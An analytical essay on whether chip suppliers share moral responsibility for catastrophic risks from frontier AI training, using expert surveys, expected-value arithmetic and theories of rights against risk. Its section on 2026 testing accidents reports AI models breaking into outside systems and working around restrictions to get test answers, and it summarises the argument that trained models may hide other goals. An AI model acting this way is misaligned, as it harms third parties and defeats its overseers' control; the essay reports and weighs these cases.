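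In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report much higher numbers for a much broader outcome. In late 2025, they asked 272 experts for anonymous estimates in three rounds and showed them one another's reasoning between rounds. The experts gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments carried on as usual. But the researchers counted $100 billion of damage as catastrophic, and a single bad hurricane can cause that much damage.

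| Source | Who answered, and when | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | 1,321 AI researchers, October 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, at any date | Median 5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Panel of AI experts, May–June 2026 | AI kills over a tenth of humanity within five years, at some point before 2100 | Median 2% (slow progress) or 10% (rapid) |
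| Saeri and colleagues | 272 AI experts, late 2025 | AI's dangerous capabilities cause over a million deaths, over $100 billion of damage or comparable harm to society by late 2030 | Mean 21.5% |

Prominent individuals tend to give higher estimates. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, has put the risk of extinction at 10 to 20 per cent, and Amodei sees a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Huang, by contrast, puts the risk at zero, as did some of the researchers surveyed in 2023.

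These numbers lack the kind of evidence an insurer has when it estimates the chance of a house fire from thousands of earlier fires. AI Impacts calls the survey answers rough estimates and says they change with the wording of the question, so it would be foolish to rely on the difference between 5 and 10 per cent. But the lack of good numbers doesn't prove that the risk is negligible. A supplier that claims it is would have to explain why so many of the people who know the technology best overestimate the risk by a factor of a hundred or more.

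### Accidents during testing

The danger became less hypothetical in 2026. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, while OpenAI was evaluating them. Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman called it a "significant security incident". Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, cites Reuters reporting that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible, by which time Hugging Face had gone to the FBI. OpenAI later disclosed that its models had breached several other public services.

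Nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. In October, Anthropic reported more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including US government agencies' sites, and in most cases had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

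The known damage was small. In the OpenAI case, the models were trying to get the answers to a test, and Porcaro describes the stolen data as fairly benign. Cheating on a test is very different from taking over the world, and critics claim too much if they treat these incidents as early signs of human extinction.

But these incidents weaken two defences of the supplier. Huang's advice not to ship a model that its developer can't control assumes that the danger begins when the model goes on sale, but these models did their damage during testing or internal use. The supplier might also say that competent customers will contain whatever they build. Yet two of the most experienced developers lost track of what their models were doing, and OpenAI didn't realise this for a while.

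The incidents also fit the description of the risk as a side effect, since nobody at either company wanted the break-ins. But developers do want the underlying skill. Porcaro notes that specific training in cybersecurity makes models better at exploiting weaknesses, though it is not the only cause. The danger therefore comes partly from deliberate training.

### Three meanings of "mostly beneficial"

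Most uses of frontier models are almost certainly good, and this may be what people mean when they call frontier training mostly beneficial. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Aaron Chatterji and colleagues analysed a large sample of conversations and found that nearly 80 per cent were for practical guidance, looking things up or writing. But counting uses is a poor way to judge a danger. Nuclear weapons are dangerous even though they spend nearly all their time in storage and nobody has fired one in war since 1945.

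"Mostly beneficial" can also mean that the most probable outcome is good. Many informed people expect a good outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 57.5 per cent of its experts and 69.8 per cent of its superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) expected AI to have a positive overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42 per cent of the public. Even Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that things go really badly is consistent with this meaning, because it leaves a 75 per cent chance that they don't.

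Or the speaker may mean that frontier training has positive expected value, so that the good outweighs the bad when we weight every outcome by its probability. This is a much stronger claim. A bet that pays $10 nine times out of ten and costs $1,000 the tenth time usually wins, but it loses $91 on average. Similarly, even if people nearly always used frontier models well, and training them would probably turn out fine, it could still be a terrible gamble. A bet that usually loses can also have positive expected value. Most attempts to develop a new drug fail, but the few that succeed can pay for the rest.

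The supplier's defence needs the claim about expected value. The developer is unlike a secret police force, whose use of its equipment is the problem, because most uses of its product are good. Nor is it reckless like someone who expects disaster and goes ahead anyway, since the likeliest outcome is good. But a good outcome being likely isn't enough, just as people don't let an airline fly a plane merely because it will probably land safely. Axios makes a similar comparison, with a hypothetical Boeing safety chief who announces before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

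The evidence does not show that the expected value of further training is positive. The same experts who thought rapid progress would save over a million lives a year by 2050 also thought it would raise the chance of a global catastrophe by then from 1 to 5 per cent. Whether the benefits outweigh the risks depends on how those figures combine, how bad the worst outcomes are and whether slower progress would bring most of the benefits anyway. Anyone who accepts Huang's estimate of zero risk can easily conclude that training is worthwhile. To reach the same conclusion with Hubinger's estimate, they would need to expect enormous benefits or have a good reason to think the risk would be just as high if Hubinger's employer stopped.

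### The people who would stop

Some of the strongest dissent comes from people whom the suppliers' customers hired or appointed to think about safety. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading developers of "gambling with our lives". Axios reports that Hubinger publicly backed him and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) under human control. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that same week, expects humanity to lose control permanently if anyone builds superintelligence without better alignment methods.

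In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, whose signatories included Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of modern AI. They called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Senator Bernie Sanders has since proposed such a ban in Congress. The signatories accepted that AI tools could bring great gains in health and prosperity, but objected to training runs that might produce something beyond human control. It is hard to tell which runs those are, because developers cannot predict exactly what a run will produce.

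Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go much further in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers do not write a model's goals into it. Training only selects for outputs that score well, and many different goals could produce high scores. A model can therefore behave well in training and pursue something else once it is powerful enough to have other options. If it were much cleverer than people, it would have reason to stop them from interfering and to take the resources they live on. They conclude that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, which no amount of help with emails or malaria could make up for. They therefore deny even that the most likely outcome of continuing is good.

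The incidents of 2026 lend some support to Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, because models under test, trying to get a good result, did things nobody had asked them to do. But the developers eventually found the problem and changed their procedures, which is how engineers have made most dangerous technologies safer. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this works only while mistakes are survivable, because a lesson learned from a weak model may not hold for one that can outwit its testers, and nobody would be left to learn from the first serious failure.

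More hopeful researchers disagree with them mainly on this point, and evidence from today's models cannot fully settle it. Near-certainty of extinction seems too strong, because it requires every step of the argument to hold despite whatever precautions people take in the meantime, and most of the surveyed researchers put the risk far lower. But rejecting near-certainty isn't enough to justify the supplier's sales, because a critic who thinks the argument is 90 per cent likely to be wrong must still take account of a 10 per cent risk.

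They would also stop less than it might seem. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty under which governments would limit the scale of training but let people keep the AI applications they already have. Because the parties would not trust one another, inspectors would check compliance largely by tracking the chips.

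## Calculating harm and benefit through two layers of use

A supplier could accept that frontier training is dangerous and still think its own business is overwhelmingly harmless, because many of its chips go elsewhere and most training ends well. Testing that belief takes five quantities:

- *s* is the share of the supplier's sales that goes to frontier training.
- *p* is the chance that this training leads to a catastrophe.
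- *L* is the number of lives lost if it does.
- *d* is the amount by which the supplier's sales raise *p*.
- *B* is the number of lives that the extra supply saves on average.

All their values here are hypothetical, chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow. Nobody has a reliable way to measure *d* for a real supplier.

Suppose the chips go to frontier training in 30 per cent of sales (*s* = 0.3), and the training goes wrong in 2 per cent of those cases (*p* = 0.02). A sale ends badly only if both happen, so *s* × *p*, or 0.6 per cent, of sales end badly. The remaining 1 − *s* × *p*, or 99.4 per cent, are benign.

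That seemingly excellent record is an average of two very different futures. In one, which has a 98 per cent chance, every sale ends well. In the other, 30 per cent of the supplier's sales went to training that caused a catastrophe. The other 70 per cent went to film studios and drug companies, but their staff would be among the dead, so those sales would be little comfort.

The benign share also leaves out how many people might die, so we need to calculate the expected harm, *d* × *L*. Suppose the supplier's sales raise the chance of catastrophe from 1.95 to 2 per cent, so that *d* is 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000. Let *L* be 8.2 billion, roughly everyone alive. Expected deaths are 0.0005 × 8.2 billion, or 4.1 million. This figure averages a small chance that everyone dies with a large chance that nobody does, so neither outcome involves 4.1 million deaths.

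Marks (2022) finds a similar mistake in planning against asteroids. Governments concentrate on those that could destroy a city, because they are the most likely to hit Earth, and neglect the much rarer ones that could end civilisation.

If *B* is 1 million, the supplier's sales cause about four deaths for each life they save. They break even when *d* × *L* equals *B*, so *d* would have to be 1 million divided by 8.2 billion, or about 1 in 8,200 (0.012 per cent). The total risk *p* limits *d*, because a supplier can't add more risk than there is. If *p* were below 1 in 8,200, even a supplier responsible for all of it would pass. If *p* is 2 per cent, the supplier passes only if it accounts for less than about a 160th of the risk. Huang's case therefore depends heavily on his belief that the risk is zero.

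Huang and Patel also disagreed about *d*, though neither used the term. Huang told Patel that Anthropic had trained Mythos on a "fairly mundane amount" of computing power, and that China already had more than enough to do the same. If a buyer already has enough computing power to be dangerous, more chips add little risk. Patel denied that there was such a threshold, and said that a million copies of an AI hacker would be much more dangerous than a thousand.

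Patel also gave a reason why *d* might be negative for some buyers. He suggested that Anthropic reached this level of skill first because American developers had more computing power, and that it could therefore give other companies time to repair their software. So selling chips to a careful developer might reduce the risk, if a careless one would otherwise have got there first and the careful one uses its lead to protect people.

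If other sellers would replace most of the supplier's chips, *d* and *B* both shrink, but the balance of harm and benefit doesn't improve. If they would replace nine-tenths, for example, the supplier's sales cause 410,000 expected deaths and save 100,000 lives, which is still about four deaths for each life saved.

### Discounting twice

A supplier might object to the figure of 4.1 million because only 30 per cent of its sales go to frontier training, which has only a 2 per cent chance of going wrong. Multiplying 4.1 million by 0.3 and then by 0.02 gives 24,600 deaths, far fewer than the million lives saved.

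But *d* already accounts for both facts. The film studio's chips added nothing to the risk of catastrophe, so they added nothing to *d*. And *d* is a small probability, so it allows for the good chance that nothing goes wrong. By multiplying again, the supplier discounts the harm twice for the same reasons and turns a net loss of 3.1 million lives into an apparent gain of more than 975,000.

Multiplying by *s* does make sense when a supplier doesn't know who will use a particular batch. Suppose a batch would raise the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 20,000 if a frontier developer got it, which comes to 410,000 expected deaths. If the supplier sells it through a distributor and it has a 30 per cent chance of reaching a developer, the figure is 123,000. If the developer buys the batch directly, *s* is 1 and the figure is 410,000. The supplier's sales to other customers don't change that figure.

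The largest suppliers usually know when they are dealing with a frontier developer. Huang told Patel that Nvidia makes sure American labs hear about its new chips first and have the first chance to buy them. A supplier can't justify a sale like that by pointing to the outer layer of use, so it has to argue that the training itself is worth the risk.

The supplier also has to count only the benefits of selling to the developer. Suppose drug companies that use the chips in their own research save 400,000 of the million lives. The supplier could keep those customers and still turn the developer away, so it can't use those 400,000 lives to justify that sale. That leaves 600,000 lives saved against 4.1 million expected deaths, or nearly seven deaths for each life saved.

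### An arms sale in the same terms

Suppose a company sells missiles to a government that fears invasion, as Poland's does. Buyers want missiles for armed force, so *s* is 1. Assume a 20 per cent chance, *p*, that this government or a later one uses them in an unjust war. Such a war would kill 20,000 people, and the sale makes it 5 percentage points more likely, so the sale adds 1,000 expected deaths.

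Deterrence counts as a benefit. Suppose the missiles reduce the chance of an invasion that would kill 100,000 people from 5 per cent to 3 per cent. On average this saves 2,000 lives, although nobody will be able to identify the people saved. The count leaves out any invading soldiers the buyer kills in self-defence, which favours the arms company.

By benign share, the missile sale looks much worse than the chip sales, at 80 per cent against 99.4. By deaths for each life saved it looks much better, at 0.5 against 4.1. But the order changes easily with the inputs:

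| Sale (all values stipulated) | Benign share | Expected deaths | Lives saved | Deaths per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, as first described | 99.4% | 4.1 million | 1 million | 4.1 |
| Chips, if *d* is 1 in 20,000 | 99.4% | 410,000 | 1 million | 0.41 |
| Chips, if *B* is ten times larger | 99.4% | 4.1 million | 10 million | 0.41 |
| Missiles for a threatened government | 80% | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.5 |
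| Missiles for a repressive government | 40% | 4,000 | 500 | 8 |
| Missiles for a threatened government, with a small added risk of nuclear war | about 80% | 11,000 | 2,000 | 5.5 |

The repressive government has a 60 per cent chance of using its missiles unjustly, and the sale accounts for 20 percentage points of that. In the last row, the sale also adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of a nuclear war that kills 100 million people. Arms sales can carry small risks of enormous harm, so a critic who counts such risks when judging chip sales should count them here too.

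With the other values unchanged, the chip sales do less expected harm per life saved than the missile sales to the threatened government once *d* falls below about 1 in 16,400. That is about an eighth of the original 1 in 2,000, and estimates of the total risk vary by much more than a factor of eight, so we can't conclude from the example which trade is worse. But it shows that a supplier can have a far higher benign share than an arms company and still do more expected harm for each life it saves.

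### Separable uses and joint effects

Gaming and frontier training are *separable uses* of chips because they are different acts and a supplier can allow one while refusing the other. A benefit and a risk are *joint effects* when they come from the same act, so anyone who refuses the risk also loses or changes the benefit.

Claude Mythos Preview shows how this happens. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to break into software. Its skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision, which made it better at both repairing and exploiting flaws. The overlap isn't surprising, since both tasks require finding the flaw first.

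Finding a flaw and exploiting it are still different skills. A month earlier, Anthropic had described its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Given a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 produced a working attack twice in several hundred attempts. For a while, defenders had much of the benefit with little of the danger. Mythos Preview then produced working attacks 181 times. A developer could try to preserve the gap between the two skills by leaving out specialised training in cybersecurity, but the gap closed here because the model became a better programmer, which customers want.

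Developers can partly separate the uses again when they decide who gets the finished model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists Nvidia among the companies that received it first, so a supplier was among the first to benefit from the skill. In October, Anthropic introduced three levels of access for security professionals. OpenAI similarly limited its Astra model's most powerful cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

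These restrictions give defenders time to fix flaws. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, software makers had patched less than 1 per cent of the flaws the model had found. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more than attackers in the long run, as they did from earlier tools that search for bugs automatically. But they accept that attackers could gain more at first if developers release such models carelessly. A supplier that counts only the eventual benefit will therefore overestimate *B*.

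People can also exaggerate the danger. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports sceptics' argument that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as good as Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity tests, yet its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. This is some evidence that the threat was smaller than people feared, but we should also expect a single launch to be uneventful if the chance of disaster was 1 in 2,000.

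Restricting customers works only if the danger begins with them. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found weaknesses, while testing unreleased models, in some of the cryptography that keeps messages and bank details secret on the internet. The weaknesses had always been there. People who run the affected systems need to know about them so that they can switch to something stronger, but an attacker could use the same knowledge to break in.

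In this case the companies couldn't separate the uses by choosing their customers, because they made the discovery before there were any customers. They told the US government, restricted access to the findings and kept their methods secret. They say there is no immediate threat to the public. Three days earlier, the National Security Agency had urged operators of national security systems to move faster to newer encryption (Otto 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

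The newer encryption may benefit from the same skill. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how researchers had used Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, without affecting any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought this was an ideal time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world is still moving to new standards. If a weak candidate fails now, nobody has to replace it later, and people can be more confident in those that survive. Green added that this would not hold if AI broke all of them.

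Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* predicts that models will improve in many other fields that "can empower attackers and defenders alike". In those fields too, a supplier will be unable to support a skill's defensive uses without also supporting its offensive ones.

At the outer layer, a supplier can choose among customers by asking what they want the chips for, because a film studio and a frontier developer will give different answers. At the inner layer, that question doesn't help the supplier choose, because careful and careless developers will both truthfully say they want to build a useful general-purpose model. They differ in how carefully they train and test it.

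The break-in at Hugging Face, which nobody at OpenAI intended, shows why the supplier should care about this. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner. A tear gas seller who asks about a police force's intentions may learn that it plans to attack peaceful protesters, but the same question about OpenAI would have told a chip seller nothing about the risk of a break-in. The chip seller might have learned something about that risk by asking how OpenAI isolates models during tests and how quickly it notices an escape.

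A developer's precautions can also change the result. If they cut *d* by four-fifths, from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 10,000, expected deaths fall from 4.1 million to 820,000. That is fewer than the million lives saved, provided the precautions don't reduce the benefits too much.

### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

A supplier might object that this whole method lets a critic condemn almost anything by imagining a big enough disaster. In the original example, there is a 1,999 in 2,000 chance that the supplier's sales make no difference to whether a catastrophe happens. Yet the remaining 1 in 2,000 chance outweighs a million lives saved because *L* is so large.

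Christian Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) discusses Nick Bostrom's estimate that future civilisation might support the equivalent of 10⁵² human lives. Bostrom concluded that even if this estimate has only a 1 per cent chance of being right, reducing the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth vastly more than saving a billion lives today. Tarsney points out that this reasoning could require us to give up enormous good in the present for a chance of around 10⁻³⁰ of a greater good, and he proposes an alternative to expected value for such cases.

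Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying man with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but works with a probability of 0.999. The man accepts, and the devil offers a hundred years for another small cut in the odds. Each swap looks worthwhile, so the man keeps accepting. He dies that night after 50,000 swaps, holding a ticket for an unimaginably long life that had less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

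Beckstead and Thomas show that every way of valuing gambles has one of three unattractive features. "Reckless" theories require people to give up any certain good for a tiny chance of something vastly better. "Timid" theories allow people to refuse an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. Under the remaining theories, A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. Maximizing expected value is reckless if there is no limit to how valuable an outcome can be.

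But the supplier's case is very different from the devil's. A chance of 1 in 2,000 is more than 10²⁶ times larger than Tarsney's 10⁻³⁰, and people routinely guard against much smaller risks, such as the risk of dying on a single drive, which they reduce by wearing seat belts. *L* is also capped at the number of people now alive, so the critic can't keep raising the stakes as the probability falls.

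The objection is much stronger against a critic who removes that cap. If *L* were 10⁵² future lives, the sales would fail unless *d* was below 10⁻⁴⁶, and no supplier could show that. The supplier could reply, just as plausibly, that its chips have a tiny chance of preventing some other extinction, perhaps by helping to deflect an asteroid. Neither side could win that argument, so the critic would do better to count only people alive today.

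Some philosophers would ignore any probability below a fixed threshold. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* defends this as a way to avoid chasing tiny chances without claiming that future lives matter less. According to a *Summary* on the Effective Altruism Forum, Petra Kosonen's *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* discusses two historical thresholds. The Comte de Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, the chance that a man of 56 would die on a given day, which he thought most people ignored. The Marquis de Condorcet suggested 1 in 144,768.

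Neither threshold would help the supplier in the original example, because 1 in 2,000 is above both. Buffon's would never change the verdict while *B* is 1 million, because the sales already break even when *d* is 1 in 8,200, which is above his threshold. If *B* were only 100,000, however, the sales would break even at 1 in 82,000, and someone who followed Buffon would approve of them at 1 in 50,000, even though their expected harm would exceed their expected benefit.

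Even that assumes the threshold applies to *d*. A catastrophe has a 2 per cent chance with the supplier's sales and a 1.95 per cent chance without them, and both are far too large to ignore. To dismiss the risk it adds, the supplier would have to ignore small *differences* in probability, which is harder to defend. By the same reasoning, a factory could poison a river a little more each year and dismiss each year's increase in cancer risk as too small to count.

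Whether a risk falls below a threshold also depends on how people describe the possibilities. Barrington (2022) makes this objection in *Deontological decision theory*, and Beckstead and Thomas make a similar one. A 2 per cent chance of catastrophe could be described as 500 different disasters, each with a chance of 1 in 25,000. Someone who used Buffon's threshold would then ignore every one of them, even though the total risk was still 2 per cent.

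Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version of the rule, which ranks outcomes from worst to best and gives almost no weight to just the extreme ends. It would still count a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe, no matter how many smaller chances someone split it into. But Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise rule of this kind either leads back to chasing tiny chances or makes people's preferences circular, so that they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

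A supplier may finally argue that any single contract adds very little. Kosonen's asteroid example shows the flaw in this argument. Suppose an asteroid is approaching and we have many cheap defences. Each is very unlikely to work, but launching them all would almost certainly stop it. If we ignore small chances, we launch none and the asteroid hits us. Kosonen suggests that people should consider what they can achieve together. A commenter on the summary objects that someone who cares only about welfare has no reason to do so, because nobody controls what everyone else does.

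Kosonen's suggestion is unnecessary with ordinary expected value. Suppose ten contracts each raise the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 20,000. Each increase is below Buffon's threshold, so someone who applied the threshold to each contract separately would count no harm. Multiplying each increase by *L* gives 410,000 expected deaths per contract and 4.1 million for all ten, whether one supplier signs them all or ten suppliers sign one each.

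## Deciding whether the developer wrongs the people it puts at risk

A supplier can be an accomplice only if the developer wrongs someone. Similarly, a driver who waits outside a bank is not an accomplice to robbery if his passengers are only withdrawing their own money. Even if the developer wrongs nobody, the supplier could still do some separate wrong, such as lying about its chips.

The developer is harder to judge than a bank robber because the catastrophe it risks hasn't happened and may never happen. A supplier has to decide whether to sell before the outcome is known, so it needs to work out whether the developer already wrongs people by exposing them to the danger, even if no one is ever hurt.

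### The paralysis problem

In *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition* (2024), the philosopher Martin Smith describes someone who loads one chamber of a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at a sleeping man and pulls the trigger. The gun doesn't fire and the man never finds out, so he suffers neither injury nor fear. Most people would still say that the gunman wronged him, and that a bystander would have been justified in using force to prevent it. This suggests that people have a right not to be put at risk of harm, as well as a right not to be harmed.

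If that right covered every risk, almost no action would be permissible. Philosophers call this the *paralysis problem*. Making toast adds perhaps a one-in-billions chance of a fire that kills a neighbour, and driving to work is much more dangerous.

One solution is to allow any risk whose total expected benefit is greater than its total expected harm. This permits making toast and driving, but it ignores who gets the benefit and who bears the risk. Under this rule, a factory could contaminate one village's well as long as enough distant customers saved a little money. *Risk, Overdiagnosis and Ethical Justifications* (Rogers, Entwistle and Carter, 2019) summarises a further objection from the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, that the rule leaves no room for extra caution about an unlikely catastrophe. The break-even arithmetic for chip sales also counts lives lost and saved without considering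 whose they are.

### Rights and thresholds

Judith Jarvis Thomson discussed the idea that people have a right only against risks above some threshold. Smith explains why this doesn't work. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 500,000, and the gunman picks his revolver at random from 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, only one of which holds a bullet. The chance of death is 1 in 600,000, so on this view he infringes no right, even though he still shouldn't point the gun at anyone.

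A threshold for each person also makes it too easy to avoid infringing rights by spreading a risk across many people. David McCarthy gives the example of a man who can dump a toxic chemical in a pond, where it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of poisoning his neighbour, or in a river, where it has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of poisoning each of a million people. If the threshold lies between those figures, dumping the chemical in the river infringes nobody's rights, although it will probably poison someone.

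McCarthy therefore returns to the view that people have a right against every risk, but denies that infringing a right is always wrong. Someone who will die without a drug may take it from another person's stockpile if there is no time to ask. On this view, making toast infringes the neighbours' rights but is permissible because the reasons for doing it outweigh the burden on them. Smith replies that a right must be worth very little if wanting toast is enough to override it.

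Frontier training is easier to judge than any of these cases because the estimated risk is so high. Expert estimates of catastrophe run to several per cent, both for each person and for humanity as a whole, so nearly any threshold would rule training out unless those estimates are far too high. Saeri and colleagues note that many risk management frameworks would treat a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable", although they count disasters much smaller than extinction as catastrophes. For McCarthy, whether training is justified depends on the reasons for it. A possible cure for malaria is a serious reason to impose a risk, unlike a wish to release a product before a competitor does.

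The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed that people name the highest chance of extinction they would accept for the sake of advanced AI. He calls this a "Faust parameter" and puts his own at 2 per cent. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2 per cent risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

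### How a risk can wrong someone it doesn't hurt

A sceptic might say that risk is only a measure of ignorance. *Risk and Rights* (Steigleder 2012) reports such an argument by the legal philosopher Stephen Perry. Suppose a toxin in a factory makes ill the quarter of the workers who are susceptible to it. Each worker either is susceptible or isn't, so the 25 per cent figure describes the group and adds nothing to what happens to any one worker. By the same reasoning, if the developer's next model turns out to be safe, the developer has put nobody in danger.

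Perry nevertheless thinks that imposing a risk can wrong people, because they have an interest in their health and lives being secure, as well as in the health and lives themselves. John Oberdiek explains the wrong as a loss of autonomy. If someone hides traps on a common that people cross every day, a walker who steps on none of them has still lost her safe way across. She can take another road if she learns about the traps, but nobody can avoid a model that has escaped human control. So on Oberdiek's account, the developer owes people a justification even if no harm occurs.

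Steigleder tries to specify when a justification is good enough. Everyone has a right not to face a risk of serious harm "without sufficient reasons", but everyone also has a right, within limits, to do things that are risky for others. Making toast puts others at a tiny risk, but it needs no defence because forbidding it would restrict people's freedom too much. If generally permitting a risky activity would reduce other people's well-being too much, anyone who creates that risk needs sufficient reasons for it. Frontier training is clearly risky enough to need such reasons.

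### Normal and abnormal disasters

Smith's own solution separates two kinds of risk. One is probability, and the other depends on how much explanation the harm would need. If making toast burns down the house next door, there must be a special explanation, such as faulty wiring or a gas leak. If the gunman kills the sleeping man, the death needs no special explanation, however many of the revolvers were empty, because the bullet had to be in one of them. Smith argues that people have a right against harms that would be a normal result of someone's action, meaning that they would need no special explanation, even if they are very improbable.

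To defend itself, a developer that accepts this view has to show that a catastrophe would be abnormal, not just unlikely. The break-ins of July 2026 had the kind of explanation that abnormal events require, such as the misunderstanding that left Anthropic's test environment connected to the internet. But if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that training can give a model goals nobody chose, a disaster would need no special explanation, because it would be one of the ordinary outcomes of a training run. A developer that can't predict what a run will produce also has little basis for calling a bad result abnormal.

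Misuse is different because someone else's choice helps cause the harm, as when a terrorist uses a finished model to make a weapon. Smith tentatively suggests that when a harm needs such an outside cause, the person who created the risk isn't fully responsible for the harm. Still, terrorists and thieves exist, so a developer who ignores them can't claim to be surprised by what they do.

Smith's theory is less helpful for deciding how abnormal a disaster must be. It also implies that if a fence and a trespassing law kept people away from McCarthy's river, dumping the chemical might infringe nobody's rights even if someone would probably die, because anyone poisoned there would have had to climb the fence. Many people will reject that implication. Ignoring probability altogether seems unwise when the risk is extinction, and Smith allows that people may have rights against both kinds of risk.

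### Objections in advance and objections afterwards

Under contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's moral theory, an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permits it. Contractualists compare the strongest individual objection on each side and don't add objections together. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, gives the example of killing one man, Bob, to spare ten million people a slight discomfort. Bob's objection is much stronger than any one of theirs, so killing him is wrong.

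Contractualists disagree about how to handle risk. Suppose ten million people live under flight paths and never fly, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of serious injury from falling debris. Johann Frick and others compare the objections people have before anyone is hurt. Each person on the ground can object only to a one-in-a-million chance of injury, which is a weaker objection than a traveller's to losing air travel. Other contractualists compare the objections people will have once the harm has happened. We can expect about ten serious injuries, and each injured person, whoever that turns out to be, can object to the whole injury.

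To apply Frick's method to frontier training, suppose further training has a 2 per cent chance of killing everyone. A healthy woman with 60 years left can object to losing 1.2 years on average. A man dying of cancer can object to stopping, because the next models might lead to a cure. If they have a 5 per cent chance of giving him another 40 years, stopping deprives him of two years on average, and his objection is stronger than hers. If the chance is 1 per cent, he loses less than five months, and hers is stronger. Frick's method could therefore permit training, but only if the next models are likely to benefit somebody greatly.

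Judging objections afterwards is usually stricter, but perhaps not here. Endörfer calls a harm foreseeable if at least one person is almost certain to suffer it, and allows that contractualists who judge objections afterwards may discount harms that aren't foreseeable. The debris will almost certainly hit someone, so its harm is foreseeable. But a 2 per cent chance of extinction will probably kill nobody, so they may discount it, even though each person's risk is 20,000 times greater than the risk from the debris. A theory that treats falling debris more strictly than extinction needs revising, so the size of each person's risk is the better guide here.

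### A fair exchange of risks

Hansson starts from a right not to be put at risk and sets two conditions for overriding it, which Rogers and colleagues quote in full. First, the risk must be part of a social practice that works to the advantage of the person exposed, that people keep trying to make more just, and that she in effect accepts by using its benefits. Second, she must have as much influence over her exposure as everyone in her position can have without destroying those benefits.

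Driving more or less meets Hansson's conditions, since a cyclist accepts a risk from lorries but also gets her groceries from them. The exchange can involve many people. A miner, for example, takes a risk at work that benefits someone who lives beside a polluting factory. Hansson also requires the arrangement to be just, which rules out cases where workers do dangerous jobs for low wages while their employers keep nearly all the gain. Rogers and colleagues found the conditions hard to apply even to breast screening, because it wasn't clear where one practice ended and another began.

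The same difficulty arises for AI. Someone who uses a chatbot benefits from the practice and accepts it, if the practice is "AI" as a whole. But she has accepted much less if the practice is training the next, more dangerous model, since the chatbot she uses already exists. She also can't escape the risk by giving up the chatbot. The narrower description is fairer because it picks out the activity that creates the new risk.

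### A checklist for frontier training

These theories differ on what makes imposing a risk wrong, but they lead to a common set of questions. The right-hand column gives a verdict on frontier training as of the end of 2026.

| Condition | Question | Frontier training |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Have the people at risk agreed, each for themselves or by a fair vote? | Fails |
| Shared benefit | Do the people at risk also stand to gain? | Passes for many |
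| Reciprocity | Do people impose similar risks on one another? | Fails |
| Precautions | Does the developer take every reasonable precaution? | Passes in part |
| Compensation | Can the developer make good the harm? | Passes only for smaller accidents |
| Legitimate approval | Has a body that answers to the people at risk accepted this level of risk? | Mostly fails |

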